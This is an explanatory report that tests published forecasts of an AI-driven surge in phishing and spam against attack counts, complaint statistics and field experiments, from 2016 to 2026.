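# Did the predicted surge in AI-generated phishing and spam happen?

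## The forecasts in brief and how they can be checked

From 2016 on, security researchers, AI companies, police bodies and consultancies forecast that AI able to write fluent text would bring a surge of phishing, spam and online fraud. The test of these forecasts began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes such text on request. AI came to write much of the spam, about half by April 2025 according to an estimate in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which the email-security company Barracuda produced with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. However, the main counts of phishing attacks conflict over whether there was a recent jump, and the losses victims report have kept rising, as they did before ChatGPT.

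### Terms

Phishing is a message or website that poses as a trusted party to obtain credentials, money or access. A standard example is an email that appears to come from a bank and links to a copy of the bank's login page. Agencies define phishing differently. One of the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers only email and websites. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, also includes text messages and phone calls in its definition. Whether a forecast about phishing came true can therefore depend on which statistics are used to check it.

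Spear phishing is phishing written for one named person using facts about them, such as their employer, a colleague's name or a recent trip. The engineering association IEEE repeats a looser NIST definition, which covers any highly targeted phishing attack.

Spam is unsolicited bulk messages or content, whether fraudulent or merely commercial. It includes mass advertisements for legitimate products such as vitamins, so an increase in spam does not necessarily mean an increase in crime.

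Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which the sender of an email poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain a payment or data. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, describes a current example in its quarterly *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). A gang sends a company a fake invoice for executive coaching and adds a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the company's executives to make the bill look approved.

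A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Attackers can use an LLM to draft new messages, translate old ones or reword them in many ways. The AI share is the fraction of malicious or unwanted messages that an LLM wrote, translated or reworded.

### From message to loss

A fraudulent message earns its sender nothing until somebody pays, and most messages drop out on the way. In simplified form:

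total loss = messages sent × share delivered × share that act × share of those who pay × average loss

Of all the messages sent by attackers, the share delivered is the fraction that gets past spam filters into an inbox. The share that act is the fraction of delivered messages whose recipient does what the sender wants, such as clicking a link, opening a file or replying. Researchers usually measure it as the click rate, the fraction of recipients who click the link. The share of those who pay includes both people who transfer money themselves and people whose accounts a thief empties with the password they typed in. The average loss is the amount lost per paying victim.

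Suppose attackers send a million messages. Filters let through one in ten, which leaves 100,000. One recipient in a hundred acts, which leaves 1,000, and one in twenty of those pays, which leaves 50. At $1,000 each, the total loss is $50,000. Now suppose people wrote all of the messages last year and an LLM writes half of them this year. If filters and readers respond to both kinds in the same way, the total loss is still $50,000. The AI share can change the total only if it changes the number of messages sent, the fraction that get past filters, the fraction of recipients who act or pay, or the average payment.

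One way AI could raise losses is by writing messages that get a better response. Let *s* be the share of messages written by AI, and *r* the response to an AI-written message divided by the response to a human-written one. The total loss is then multiplied by 1 + *s* × (*r* − 1). If *s* is one half and *r* is 1, the loss stays at $50,000. It rises by a tenth, to $55,000, if *r* is 1.2, and doubles to $100,000 if *r* is 3.

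There is reason to expect *r* to exceed 1. Hao, the lead author of the university study behind Barracuda's estimate, said in a Columbia Engineering announcement that cleaner text makes spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing, which would raise both the share of spam delivered and the share of recipients who act on it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a field experiment in which LLM-written spear phishing drew almost three times the click rate of generic phishing, and the gap appeared whether a person or an LLM had written the generic emails. So the gain came from the personal detail, which an LLM can add with very little effort. An LLM that only corrects a spammer's grammar may leave *r* close to 1.

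AI could also increase losses by raising the volume of messages, but the share of messages written by AI is a poor guide to volume. If that share is 50%, attackers may have used an LLM to write half of their usual million messages and sent no more than before. Or they may have sent the usual million and added another million written by AI, which would double losses to $100,000 if nothing else changed. Other things often do change, however. If filters respond to the extra traffic by letting through one message in twenty instead of one in ten, losses fall back to $50,000.

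Losses can also change because of the later stages of a scam, with no change at the start. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, recorded a 25% rise in reported fraud losses in 2024, to more than $12.5 billion, while the number of reports remained stable. The proportion of people filing reports who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. If the number of reports was exactly the same, the number of people who lost money rose by 41%, so the average loss must have fallen by about a tenth. In 2025 reported losses reached $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. An FTC official attributed the increase partly to a sharp rise in the number of people losing $100,000 or more, which would push the average loss up. AI may have contributed to either change, but the totals alone cannot show whether it did.

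The chain also needs a separate calculation for each kind of fraud. In the FBI's figures for 2025, the average loss was about $1,100 per phishing or spoofing complaint and about $123,000 per BEC complaint, so one more BEC complaint adds as much to total losses as more than a hundred phishing complaints. A technology that helped criminals only with BEC could therefore raise losses substantially with little change in the number of attacks.

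### Four predictions in one word

The word "surge" runs together four predictions, which call for different data.

| Prediction | Place in the chain | Data that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI share: LLMs write a growing part of malicious and unwanted messages | None | AI text detectors, applied to collected messages |
| Attack volume: attackers launch more attacks | Messages sent | Counts of phishing sites and emails |
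| Success rate: a given attack works more often | Shares delivered, acting and paying | Field experiments |
| Losses: victims lose more money | The total | Complaints to authorities |

An AI text detector is software that estimates whether an LLM produced a text. Its main weakness is that it can both flag human writing and miss AI writing. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing will put the AI share at 5% in a mailbox that contains no AI text. Barracuda and its partners worked out their detectors' false alarm rate by running them on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. The rate of missed AI text is harder to estimate because attackers do not label their AI-written emails, so researchers have to make their own test samples. A security company's collection also includes only what attackers sent to its customers, so it may not represent email worldwide.

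APWG's attack statistics count unique phishing sites, and APWG notes that attackers may advertise one site through thousands of customised links. If LLMs allowed a gang to send ten times as many emails for the same fake login page, the count would not change. The counts also depend on reporting, and mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG because they flag the forwarded message as an attack. The choice of sources and methods can matter a great deal too. The count in Interisle's *Phishing Activity* more than doubled between the year to April 2025 and the year to April 2026, while APWG (2026) reported almost the same number of attacks for 2025 as for 2024. The periods overlap only in part, but that is a wide gap for two measures of the same crime. Neither count records whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

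In a field experiment, researchers or employers send harmless phishing emails to real people and record what the recipients do. Of the four kinds of data, only this one allows AI-written and human-written messages to be sent under the same conditions, so it gives the clearest evidence about cause. However, the experiment ends before any money changes hands. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that imitated phishing from inside a large organisation. Recipients opened 66% of the 684 LLM-written emails, clicked the link in 13% and entered data in 5%. The success rate is therefore about thirteen times higher if success means opening the email rather than entering data, and none of the three figures measures financial loss. Results also vary with the lure. The most important limitation is that an experiment measures what a competent person can do with an LLM, which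 may be quite different from what criminals actually do with one.

Complaint statistics do measure money lost, but only the losses that victims report to an authority. According to the consumer-advocacy page *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement agencies believe that between 2% and 6.7% of victims report. The FTC estimates, after adjusting for underreporting, that losses were $196 billion in a single year, more than ten times the sum reported to it in any year. Because so few victims report, a rise in the reporting rate from 2% to 4% would double reported losses even with no additional fraud.

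Complaints are even weaker evidence about AI. In 2025 the FBI labelled complaints reporting $893 million in losses as "AI related", about 4% of all the losses reported to it. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It misses victims who did not recognise a machine-written message, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It can also include fraud committed without AI, such as a scheme that sold shares in an imaginary AI company but whose promoters wrote all the material themselves. The true cost of AI-assisted fraud could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million.

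### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that AI will make phishing worse is nearly impossible to refute, because at least one of the four quantities will probably rise in any given year. A checkable forecast specifies a quantity, a date, a baseline and an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

To be checkable, a forecast has to predict a change in something that somebody measures in a stated way, such as a doubling of the unique phishing sites in APWG's quarterly count. "A flood of convincing scams" is too vague to measure. The forecast also needs a date, because without one the forecaster can always say that the surge is still coming.

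A forecast can be right or wrong depending on the baseline, which is the level from which change is measured. APWG counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, a third more than in May and the most in any month since April 2023. But the April 2023 count was 597,789, so anyone who forecast a rise from that month was wrong, as attacks had fallen by almost 30%. Some series have no usable baseline yet. The FBI's comparison of complaints by people over 60 gives a figure for AI-related complaints in 2025 but lists them as not captured in 2023 and 2024, so their growth is unknown.

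The counterfactual, what would have happened without the technology, is the hardest of the four to supply. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. They then doubled again, to $20.9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who predicted at the end of 2022 that AI would double reported losses within three years would have specified the quantity, the date and the baseline, and would have got the number right. But the correct number would be very weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because losses had more than doubled in the previous two years with almost no contribution from ChatGPT.

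Nobody can observe what phishing and spam would have been like without AI. Researchers can estimate it by extending the earlier trend, but this assumes that whatever drove the trend would have continued at the same pace. They can also compare kinds of fraud that use AI heavily with kinds that use it little, but these may differ in other ways. A fair comparison has to remove AI from both attacks and defenses. Barracuda points out that AI and machine learning are improving the detection of malicious email too, so without the technology scams would have been clumsier and filters somewhat less effective.

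## Warnings before ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

Forecasters who wrote about phishing before ChatGPT had almost no criminal use of AI to observe. They relied on experiments by security researchers, arguments about the cost of attacks and, later, criminals' discussions in online forums. Few gave a date or a quantity, so later counts of attacks can neither confirm nor refute most of what they wrote.

### The Twitter experiment of 2016

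In August 2016 Seymour and Tully, two data scientists from the security company ZeroFOX, presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote and posted spear phishing messages on Twitter without human help. As described in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016), the program first sorted Twitter users by their profiles to find people who looked easy to fool or valuable to an attacker. For each target it then found the words they tweeted most often and the hour at which they usually posted. A neural network wrote a short message around one of those words, and the program posted it during that hour with a shortened link. According to their slides from Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, training the network took five and a half days on a rented computer at 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total.

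In a pilot, the program sent 90 messages to people who had used the hashtag #cat. The click rate was 17% after two hours and between 30% and 66% after two days, a wide range because the researchers could not always tell people from bots. The lower figure includes only the 27 clicks they traced to Twitter's own link service, while the upper one includes clicks from every distinct location, some of which bots may have made.

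Seymour and Tully compared this with click rates of 5% to 14% for mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing written by hand, but those figures came from other researchers' work, published between 2006 and 2014, on different people and kinds of message. A two-hour contest between the program and a person gives a more direct comparison. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks, while the program reached 819 and got 275. The program got 5.6 times as many clicks, mostly because it reached four times as many people. Its click rate was only about 1.4 times as high (34% against 25%), and the person was just pasting messages under different hashtags.

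The experiment showed that a machine could choose targets and topics at scale, but because it used Twitter, it did not show that a machine could write a convincing email. Seymour and Tully chose Twitter partly because its users tolerated broken English. An earlier project had used a simpler text generator to email phishers themselves, and only two of 41 replied, because the English was noticeably flawed.

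Seymour told MIT Technology Review that spear phishing by hand takes "tens of minutes per target" and that automation would allow it at a much larger scale. The slides included a warning that criminals would have the same capability "soon". That forecast has no deadline and does not cover whether criminals would use the capability.

### Scale against targeting

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made the general argument behind such experiments. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups. Spear phishing works better than generic phishing, but somebody has to pick the target, research their contacts and write a plausible message. Generic phishing skips this work and makes money despite very low success rates because it goes to so many people.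 The report argued that attackers could send targeted messages in bulk if software did the research and writing.

A made-up example shows why this would change who gets attacked. Suppose researching and writing each message takes half an hour, which the attacker values at $5, and one target in a thousand loses $1,000. Each message then brings in $1 on average, so the attacker loses $4. If software does the same work for one cent, the attacker makes 99 cents per message, and people who were not worth a criminal's time become worth attacking. Brundage and colleagues added that the attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

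They claimed only that AI could make the trade-off "less acute", not eliminate it. They also expected AI to help defenders, citing spam filters as an existing example, and left open which side would gain more in the long run.

The report's forecast is only partly checkable. It covers technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which gives a rough deadline of early 2023. It lists a rise in spear phishing relative to other phishing as a sign to look for, but gives no baseline or size for the rise. Counts of phishing sites would not capture such a rise, and it could happen without AI. One of the report's own examples is a Russian operation that sent tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, with no sign that AI wrote them.

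Other parts of the warning were hard to prove wrong. Brundage and colleagues expected more attacks "absent the development of adequate defenses", so if no surge came, the defenses could explain why. They described their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts. They also expected malicious use of AI to grow along with AI use in general, which is true of almost any technology.

The report's one forecast with a firm date came from a survey of people attending Black Hat, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. A single attack anywhere would have fulfilled the forecast, but even that would have been hard to confirm. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and noted that investigators might not be able to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. A year later, King et al. (2019) offered only two research experiments,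 including the Twitter test, as evidence of crime committed with AI.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, but released only a smaller version, about 8% of the full size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, gave misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing as examples of malicious use. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the announcement and the 2018 report, which had suggested that AI researchers assess the risk of misuse before they publish, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security do.

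OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" spammers using GPT-2 but did not predict that they would, so no later evidence could prove it wrong. It still had to defend its decision to withhold the model.

The argument for withholding the full GPT-2 model was that people needed time to prepare before any harm occurred. OpenAI knew that other teams could reproduce the model, but argued that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, supported withholding it. In response to people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakes possible without causing disaster, the essay argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so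 heavily on social media for the truth.

Critics objected to both the publicity and the secrecy. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the site of the AI teaching group fast.ai, presented the case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention. It did not claim to settle the question, and called for work by people from several fields who knew the history of similar problems.

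The advocates of caution accepted that secrecy also hinders research. Brundage and colleagues had noted that openness lets researchers build on each other's work, and warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse to protect their commercial interests. OpenAI conceded that nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole. Withholding a model can also hamper defenders, who need its output to build detectors. OpenAI gave detection as a reason when it finally released the full model.

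OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps, which it called staged release. A version about a quarter of the full size came out in May 2019, and one about half the full size came out in August. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model. It also reported that 72% of readers in one test group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. MIT Technology Review wrote at the time that OpenAI considered staged release and its partnerships with outside researchers worth repeating.

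In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding is also weak evidence about the full model, which the public could not use before that release.

Nine months without visible misuse would fit either side's view, because staged release may have kept GPT-2 from people who would have misused it, or criminals may never have had much use for it.

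### GPT-3 and the question of reliability

Evidence from the following months points to the second explanation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss malware and computer fraud. The researchers found a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2's first release in 2019, but fewer experiments after that and no successful deployments. By then anyone could download the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's caution was no longer holding criminals back. This weakens the claim that staged release prevented harm in 2019, but it doesn't bear on OpenAI's other aim of rehearsing a process for more capable models.

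The researchers also found that talk of misuse correlated with media coverage of language models, which gives some support to the complaint about hype. The correlation does not show that the coverage caused the talk, but press warnings may have been one way would-be criminals heard about the technology.

State-backed hackers do not discuss their work in public, so the researchers asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no change in the hackers' operations since GPT-2's release. They doubted that language models were worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text.

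The paper's explanation was that the models were unreliable. If a disinformation bot writes sense 99% of the time and nonsense 1%, a person still has to check its posts, which limits how many it can publish. The argument is weaker for bulk phishing, where most people ignore the emails anyway and a few garbled ones would do the sender little harm. It applies better to spear phishing, where one odd sentence can alert a carefully chosen target.

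The researchers concluded from this that the threat from low- and mid-skilled criminals was "not immediate", but that much more reliable models could change that. They suspected that such models would come "eventually". The forecast has no date or quantity, but unlike most of the others, it would be wrong if models became reliable and criminals still ignored them.

In early 2021, it was still unclear how much language models were likely to help criminals. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion prompted by GPT-3, left open whether low-grade spam or state disinformation was the greater concern, and how the cost of misusing a model would compare with that of other ways to reach the same goal.

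### A ranking of future crimes

Experts also tried to rank the threats against each other. In February 2019 University College London held a two-day workshop for 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government, and the results came out in 2020. Small groups wrote possible crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on grids, once for each of four qualities: harm to victims, profit to criminals, achievability, and how hard the crime would be to defeat. The organisers turned the positions into scores and combined them:

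threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime could therefore rank high only if it seemed both likely to succeed and worth worrying about. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first of 18 threats. Tailored phishing, in which AI adapts each message to its recipient, was among the six most serious. Participants rated it highly profitable, achievable and hard to defeat, but only slightly more harmful than average.

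A count of phishing attacks could not disprove this ranking, because the grids had room for only a few notes at each end, and some crimes had to be placed near the top even if none ever became common. The participants were also looking up to 15 years ahead, into the 2030s. The ranking reflects what worried informed people in 2019, and the organisers called the results speculative.

### The Singapore test of 2021

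GPT-3 wrote well enough to be tested in phishing emails. *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reported authorised phishing exercises by a team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The team fed a target's LinkedIn profile and other public writing into Humantic AI, a commercial service that analyses personality for recruiters and sales staff. Its advice included being formal and objective. The team then had GPT-3 write the email, with this advice as its instructions.

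A person still had to choose and edit the results. In one unedited email, GPT-3 urged an employee to fill in a privacy form and correctly cited Singapore's data protection law, but set a deadline in 2018, which had already passed. *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (Schneier, 2021) relayed the researchers' remark that the emails sounded "weirdly human".

Lim said the AI method had "significantly outperformed" the manual one in two of three exercises, SC Media reported from that year's Black Hat. But the groups were small. In the first stage, a mass mailing, each method had 25 targets in one exercise, 117 in another and ten in the third, where a single click moved the rate by ten percentage points. In the second stage, the team sent AI-written spear phishing to 17 people who had proved susceptible. The manual method had done so poorly in the first stage that its second stage included no spear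 phishing. The test therefore provided no human benchmark for the personalised email that Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make cheap, though later field experiments did.

Lim and colleagues concluded that AI text services could speed up malicious phishing campaigns. Access was still an obstacle for criminals. OpenAI took between five days and six months to approve a developer and reviewed applications before launch, but the team found other providers that gave instant access without checking an email address.

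### Misuse seen by the end of 2022

By March 2022 OpenAI had found real misuse of its models, including spam that promoted dubious medical products. The company had first aimed its rules and monitoring at the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from its programming model Codex. It had named spam as a possible misuse in 2019, but its early risk assessments gave more prominence to political influence campaigns.

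The 2019 warning had therefore come true for spam in at least some cases. OpenAI gave two examples of misuse, spam and role-play of racist fantasies, but none of phishing. It was still looking for ways to share statistics on such incidents, so its account doesn't show how much spam came from language models.

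## The forecast flood of scam email, checked against phishing counts

ChatGPT made fluent machine-written text available to almost anyone with an internet connection, including criminals who might not have got through OpenAI's approval process for GPT-3. In the fourteen months after its release, Europol, two security researchers and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of more phishing, more scams or more cyber attacks in general. Most of the available counts fell instead. APWG's count reached a record in early 2023 and has been below it in every quarter since, and phishing complaints to the FBI fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2025. The exception is the consultancy Interisle's count, which more than doubled in the year to April 2026.

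### The forecasts

Europol, the EU's police agency, warned on 27 March 2023 that criminals' potential use of language models offered "a grim outlook", and singled out phishing, disinformation and cybercrime, according to Reuters' *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023). ASIS International's *Europol Research Shares How ChatGPT* reported that Europol's researchers were especially interested in whether ChatGPT could help criminals create more authentic-looking phishing campaigns, faster and on a larger scale. eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* describes the source of their evidence as workshops in which experts tried out potentially criminal uses of the chatbot. Such tests can show what ChatGPT will write for a criminal, but not how many criminals will use it this way or how many emails they will send.

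Eight days later, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) went further in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They expected a single scammer with a laptop to run "hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel", because an LLM could take over the long conversations that persuade victims to pay. They wrote that defenses would catch up eventually, but first "our signal-to-noise ratio is going to drop dramatically", meaning people would receive far more junk for each message they wanted.

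The essay gives no date or figure for this, and it is less about the volume of email than its title suggests. Schneier and Raghavan thought the real risk came after somebody replied, which experiments with AI-written phishing emails missed. A scammer whose chatbot can talk to everyone who replies doesn't need to send more first emails than before. Phishing counts are therefore a better test of the claim in the title than of the essay's argument. A 2024 article on Schneier on Security, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, was more explicit about volume.

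The NCSC made the most precise forecast. Its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, predicted that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly" lead to more cyber attacks and make them more damaging. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defines "almost certainly" as a probability between about 95% and just under 100%.

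The NCSC expected less-skilled criminals to gain most from AI in phishing and similar trickery, although from a low base. It rated the help they would get at the top of a four-step scale, and the help for organised crime groups and states one step lower. It also predicted that until 2025 language models would make phishing hard for everyone to recognise, whatever their knowledge of security.

This forecast is much easier to check than the other two because it has a direction, a deadline and a probability. However, "cyber attacks" covers far more than phishing, so phishing counts test only part of the claim. The NCSC also did not specify whether attacks would exceed their January 2024 level or only the level they would have reached without AI. The difference matters because the NCSC expected AI to strengthen defenses too, so attacks could fall overall even while AI helped criminals launch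 more of them.

The NCSC proposed its own test, which was that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This test is too easy for the forecast to pass, because any increase would count as evidence of AI use, whatever the cause. Phishing had been growing quickly for years before ChatGPT.

The NCSC published the successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It rates an increase in the volume and impact of intrusions as "highly likely" (about 80% to 90%), although its summary still says AI will "almost certainly" lead to more frequent and more intense threats. The emphasis also moved from phishing to AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws, which the NCSC now expected to be the most significant development.

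### What forecasting platforms asked

Questions on forecasting platforms have a fixed measure and deadline, which most of the published warnings lacked. However, no platform appears to have asked how many phishing attacks there would be after ChatGPT. The closest question is Metaculus' *What percent of global organizations will experience a successful email-based phishing attack*, which opened in March 2022. Its 50 forecasters gave a median of 82.5%, and the answer was 84%.

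They were nearly right, but the question could not have shown a surge in phishing. It counted each organisation once, however many phishing emails had fooled its staff, and most organisations were already in the count. A companion question about how many organisations would suffer at least ten successful attacks would have been more sensitive to volume. But that question, Metaculus' *What percent of global organizations will experience at least 10 successful email-based* (2022), resolved as ambiguous, so its 57 forecasters' estimate of 14.5% was never tested.

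Internet crime complaints were already rising quickly before LLMs. Good Judgment Open's *How many total complaints of suspected Internet crime* (2019) covered all complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, not just phishing. The 2018 total was 351,937, and the question closed at "425,000 or more" for 2019, a rise of at least a fifth in one year.

### Phishing sites since 2021

APWG's series is the most useful for testing the forecasts because it starts long before ChatGPT and comes out every quarter. It counts unique phishing sites, which APWG calls attacks. The figures below come from its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*, mainly the fourth-quarter editions for 2022 through 2025 and the second-quarter editions for 2025 and 2026.

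| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | – | – | 2,847,773 (about 712,000 a quarter) |
| 2022 | 1,025,968 | 1,097,811 | 1,270,883 | 1,350,037 | 4,744,699 |
| 2023 | 1,624,144 | 1,286,208 | 999,956 | 1,077,501 | 4,987,809 |
| 2024 | about 960,000 | 877,536 | 932,923 | 989,123 | 3.76 million |
| 2025 | 1,003,924 | 1,130,393 | 892,494 | 853,244 | 3.8 million |
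| 2026 | 971,181 | 1,069,681 | | | |

The first quarters of 2022 and 2024 are the yearly totals minus the other three quarters.

The steep growth in phishing came before ChatGPT. Communications Today's *Phishing attacks continue to shatter records through end of 2022* gives APWG's totals as 779,200 for 2019 and 1,845,814 for 2020, and by 2022 the count was six times the 2019 total. (APWG's press release put the growth at 150% a year, but the totals work out at about 83%.) Extending that trend to 2025, without assuming any effect from AI, would have predicted about 29 million attacks, more than seven times the actual 3.8 million.

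Phishing attacks reached a record in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release, up 20% from the quarter before. The timing of that rise fits the forecasts, but the 38% fall from the peak by the third quarter of 2023 does not, because criminals still had ChatGPT and the models were improving. Attacks had also grown at a similar rate before ChatGPT's release, rising 16% between the second and third quarters of 2022, according to Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks*. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2022* attributed that rise partly to persistent attacks on a few targets.

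Part of the fall in 2023 came from the loss of a source of free web addresses, which had nothing to do with how scam emails were written. Freenom, a company that gave away addresses under five national endings such as .tk and .ml, stopped doing so in January 2023. Phishers had relied on these addresses for years, and by mid-2023 they had used up their stocks. According to APWG, Freenom addresses had featured in 14% of all phishing attacks in past years. If that share still applied in early 2023, they accounted for about 227,000 attacks in the record quarter. Losing all of those would explain a little over a third of the fall of 624,000 attacks between the first and third quarters.

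One company's decision to stop giving away web addresses may therefore have changed the phishing count more than any visible effect of ChatGPT. Phishers need web addresses for their fake login pages, and LLMs do not provide free ones.

The later figures are flatter. Only one quarter, the highest on record, has exceeded the 1,350,037 attacks of the fourth quarter of 2022 since then, and the second quarter of 2026 was 21% below that level. APWG described 2025 as a year of attacks at a "high but steady pace".

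APWG's total for the second quarter of 2025 in the table is doubtful, because the three monthly counts add up to 1,050,031, about 80,000 fewer. The lower figure fits better with the total for the year, as the four quarters then come to 3.80 million instead of 3.88 million. The difference is small, but it affects whether the second quarter of 2026 was the highest since the spring of 2025 or since the end of 2023. APWG's statement that it was the highest since the third quarter of 2025 cannot be right in either case, because that quarter had only 892,494 attacks.

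### A count that doubled

Interisle's figures show a different trend, but only in the most recent year. Interisle found more than 1.8 million phishing attacks from May 2022 to April 2023. In the year to April 2025 it found 1,963,390, a rise of at most 9% over the period in which LLMs came into general use. In the year to April 2026, it found 4,251,720.

Interisle took its phishing reports for 2022–23 from four services, one of which was APWG. Yet APWG counted 4.7 million attacks in 2022, more than twice as many as Interisle found across all four services in a largely overlapping year. The two organisations must therefore be separating one attack from another in very different ways, or working from different parts of APWG's data.

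The number of reports per attack in Interisle's data has also changed, falling from about 3.3 in 2022–23 to 2.0 in 2024–25 and 1.7 in 2025–26. Over the three years, attacks rose by up to 136%, while reports rose by only 22%, from six million to 7.3 million. Some of the apparent growth in attacks may come from fewer duplicate reports or from changes in the services that supply the reports. But these can't explain most of the jump in 2025–26, when reports also rose by 87%.

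Other researchers found similar disagreements when they compared three databases for 2009 to 2025. Their paper, *Phishing Trends Over Time*, measures each trend with a statistic called tau, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and −1 if every later value is lower. PhishTank, a public list of phishing links, rose clearly (0.656), the Polish response team's data had no significant trend, and APWG's fell after 2015 (−0.486). The paper attributes the differences to how the data were collected.

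Its result for APWG is hard to accept, because APWG's published totals rose sixfold between 2019 and 2022. The study also covers only 2.3 million incidents from all three databases over 17 years, fewer than APWG counted in 2021 alone, so it must have used a much smaller set of APWG data. The study is still right that a trend in one phishing database may reflect a change in who reports to it.

### Complaints and emails

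The FBI's figures come from the public instead of the security industry. It received 300,497 phishing complaints in 2022, out of 800,944 complaints of all kinds, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years*. In 2023 it received 298,878 out of 880,418, according to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on the FBI Internet Crime 2023 report* (2024). The number was 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025. The later figures include spoofing, in which the sender fakes an address or phone number, while the 2022 figure was labeled only as phishing. The fall in phishing complaints may therefore have been slightly larger than these figures show.

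The 35% fall in complaints in 2024 probably has more to do with reporting than with crime, but its cause is unclear. Criminals switching to other channels doesn't fully explain it, because the FBI also counts phishing by text message and phone call. People may have stopped reporting attempts that failed. The average loss per complaint rose from about $173 in 2022, based on the totals in My Central Oregon's *Americans lost $10.3 billion to internet scams in 2022, the FBI says* (2023), to about $1,100 in 2025, which fits this explanation.

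AI could even have helped to lower the number of complaints, because people only report phishing they recognise, and the victim of a well-written message may not know how a thief got the password. Fewer complaints are therefore consistent with more convincing phishing, but hard to reconcile with a surge in phishing.

APWG also counts the different subject lines among the phishing emails that people send in, which gives a rough idea of how many campaigns are running. There were 252,823 in the last quarter of 2022, 68,013 a year later, 89,894 at the end of 2024 and 45,355 at the end of 2025. If criminals were using LLMs to reword their emails endlessly, one would expect the count to rise, because a new subject line for each batch would take them almost no effort.

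The counts at both ends of this series are unreliable. APWG received unusually many emails from its members and the public in late 2022, which raised the starting point. More recently, filters have blocked phishing emails that people tried to forward, which has reduced the number of reports. APWG mentioned this problem when it reported that the number of campaigns had dropped 45% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Better filtering can therefore make phishing appear to decline both because fewer people see it and because those who do see it cannot report it.

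Some independent evidence suggests that malicious email fell. IBTimes UK's *Cybercriminals using AI chatbots like ChatGPT to craft credible-looking phishing emails* reported in 2023 that Darktrace, a security company, saw the number of malicious emails drop significantly in the months after ChatGPT's release, while the emails became much more complex. Darktrace's customers may not be typical, but its observation points to fewer and better scam emails rather than the predicted surge.

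The site counts miss some email fraud, however. Fortra, a security company that supplies data to APWG, estimates that Scripted Sparrow, the BEC gang behind the fake coaching invoices, sends as many as six million targeted emails a month. The gang seeks bank transfers, not passwords, so it needs no fake login page and adds little or nothing to the number of phishing sites. Fortra first saw the gang in June 2024 and blamed it for a 136% rise in wire-transfer BEC attacks in the last quarter of 2025. APWG does not report whether the gang uses AI.

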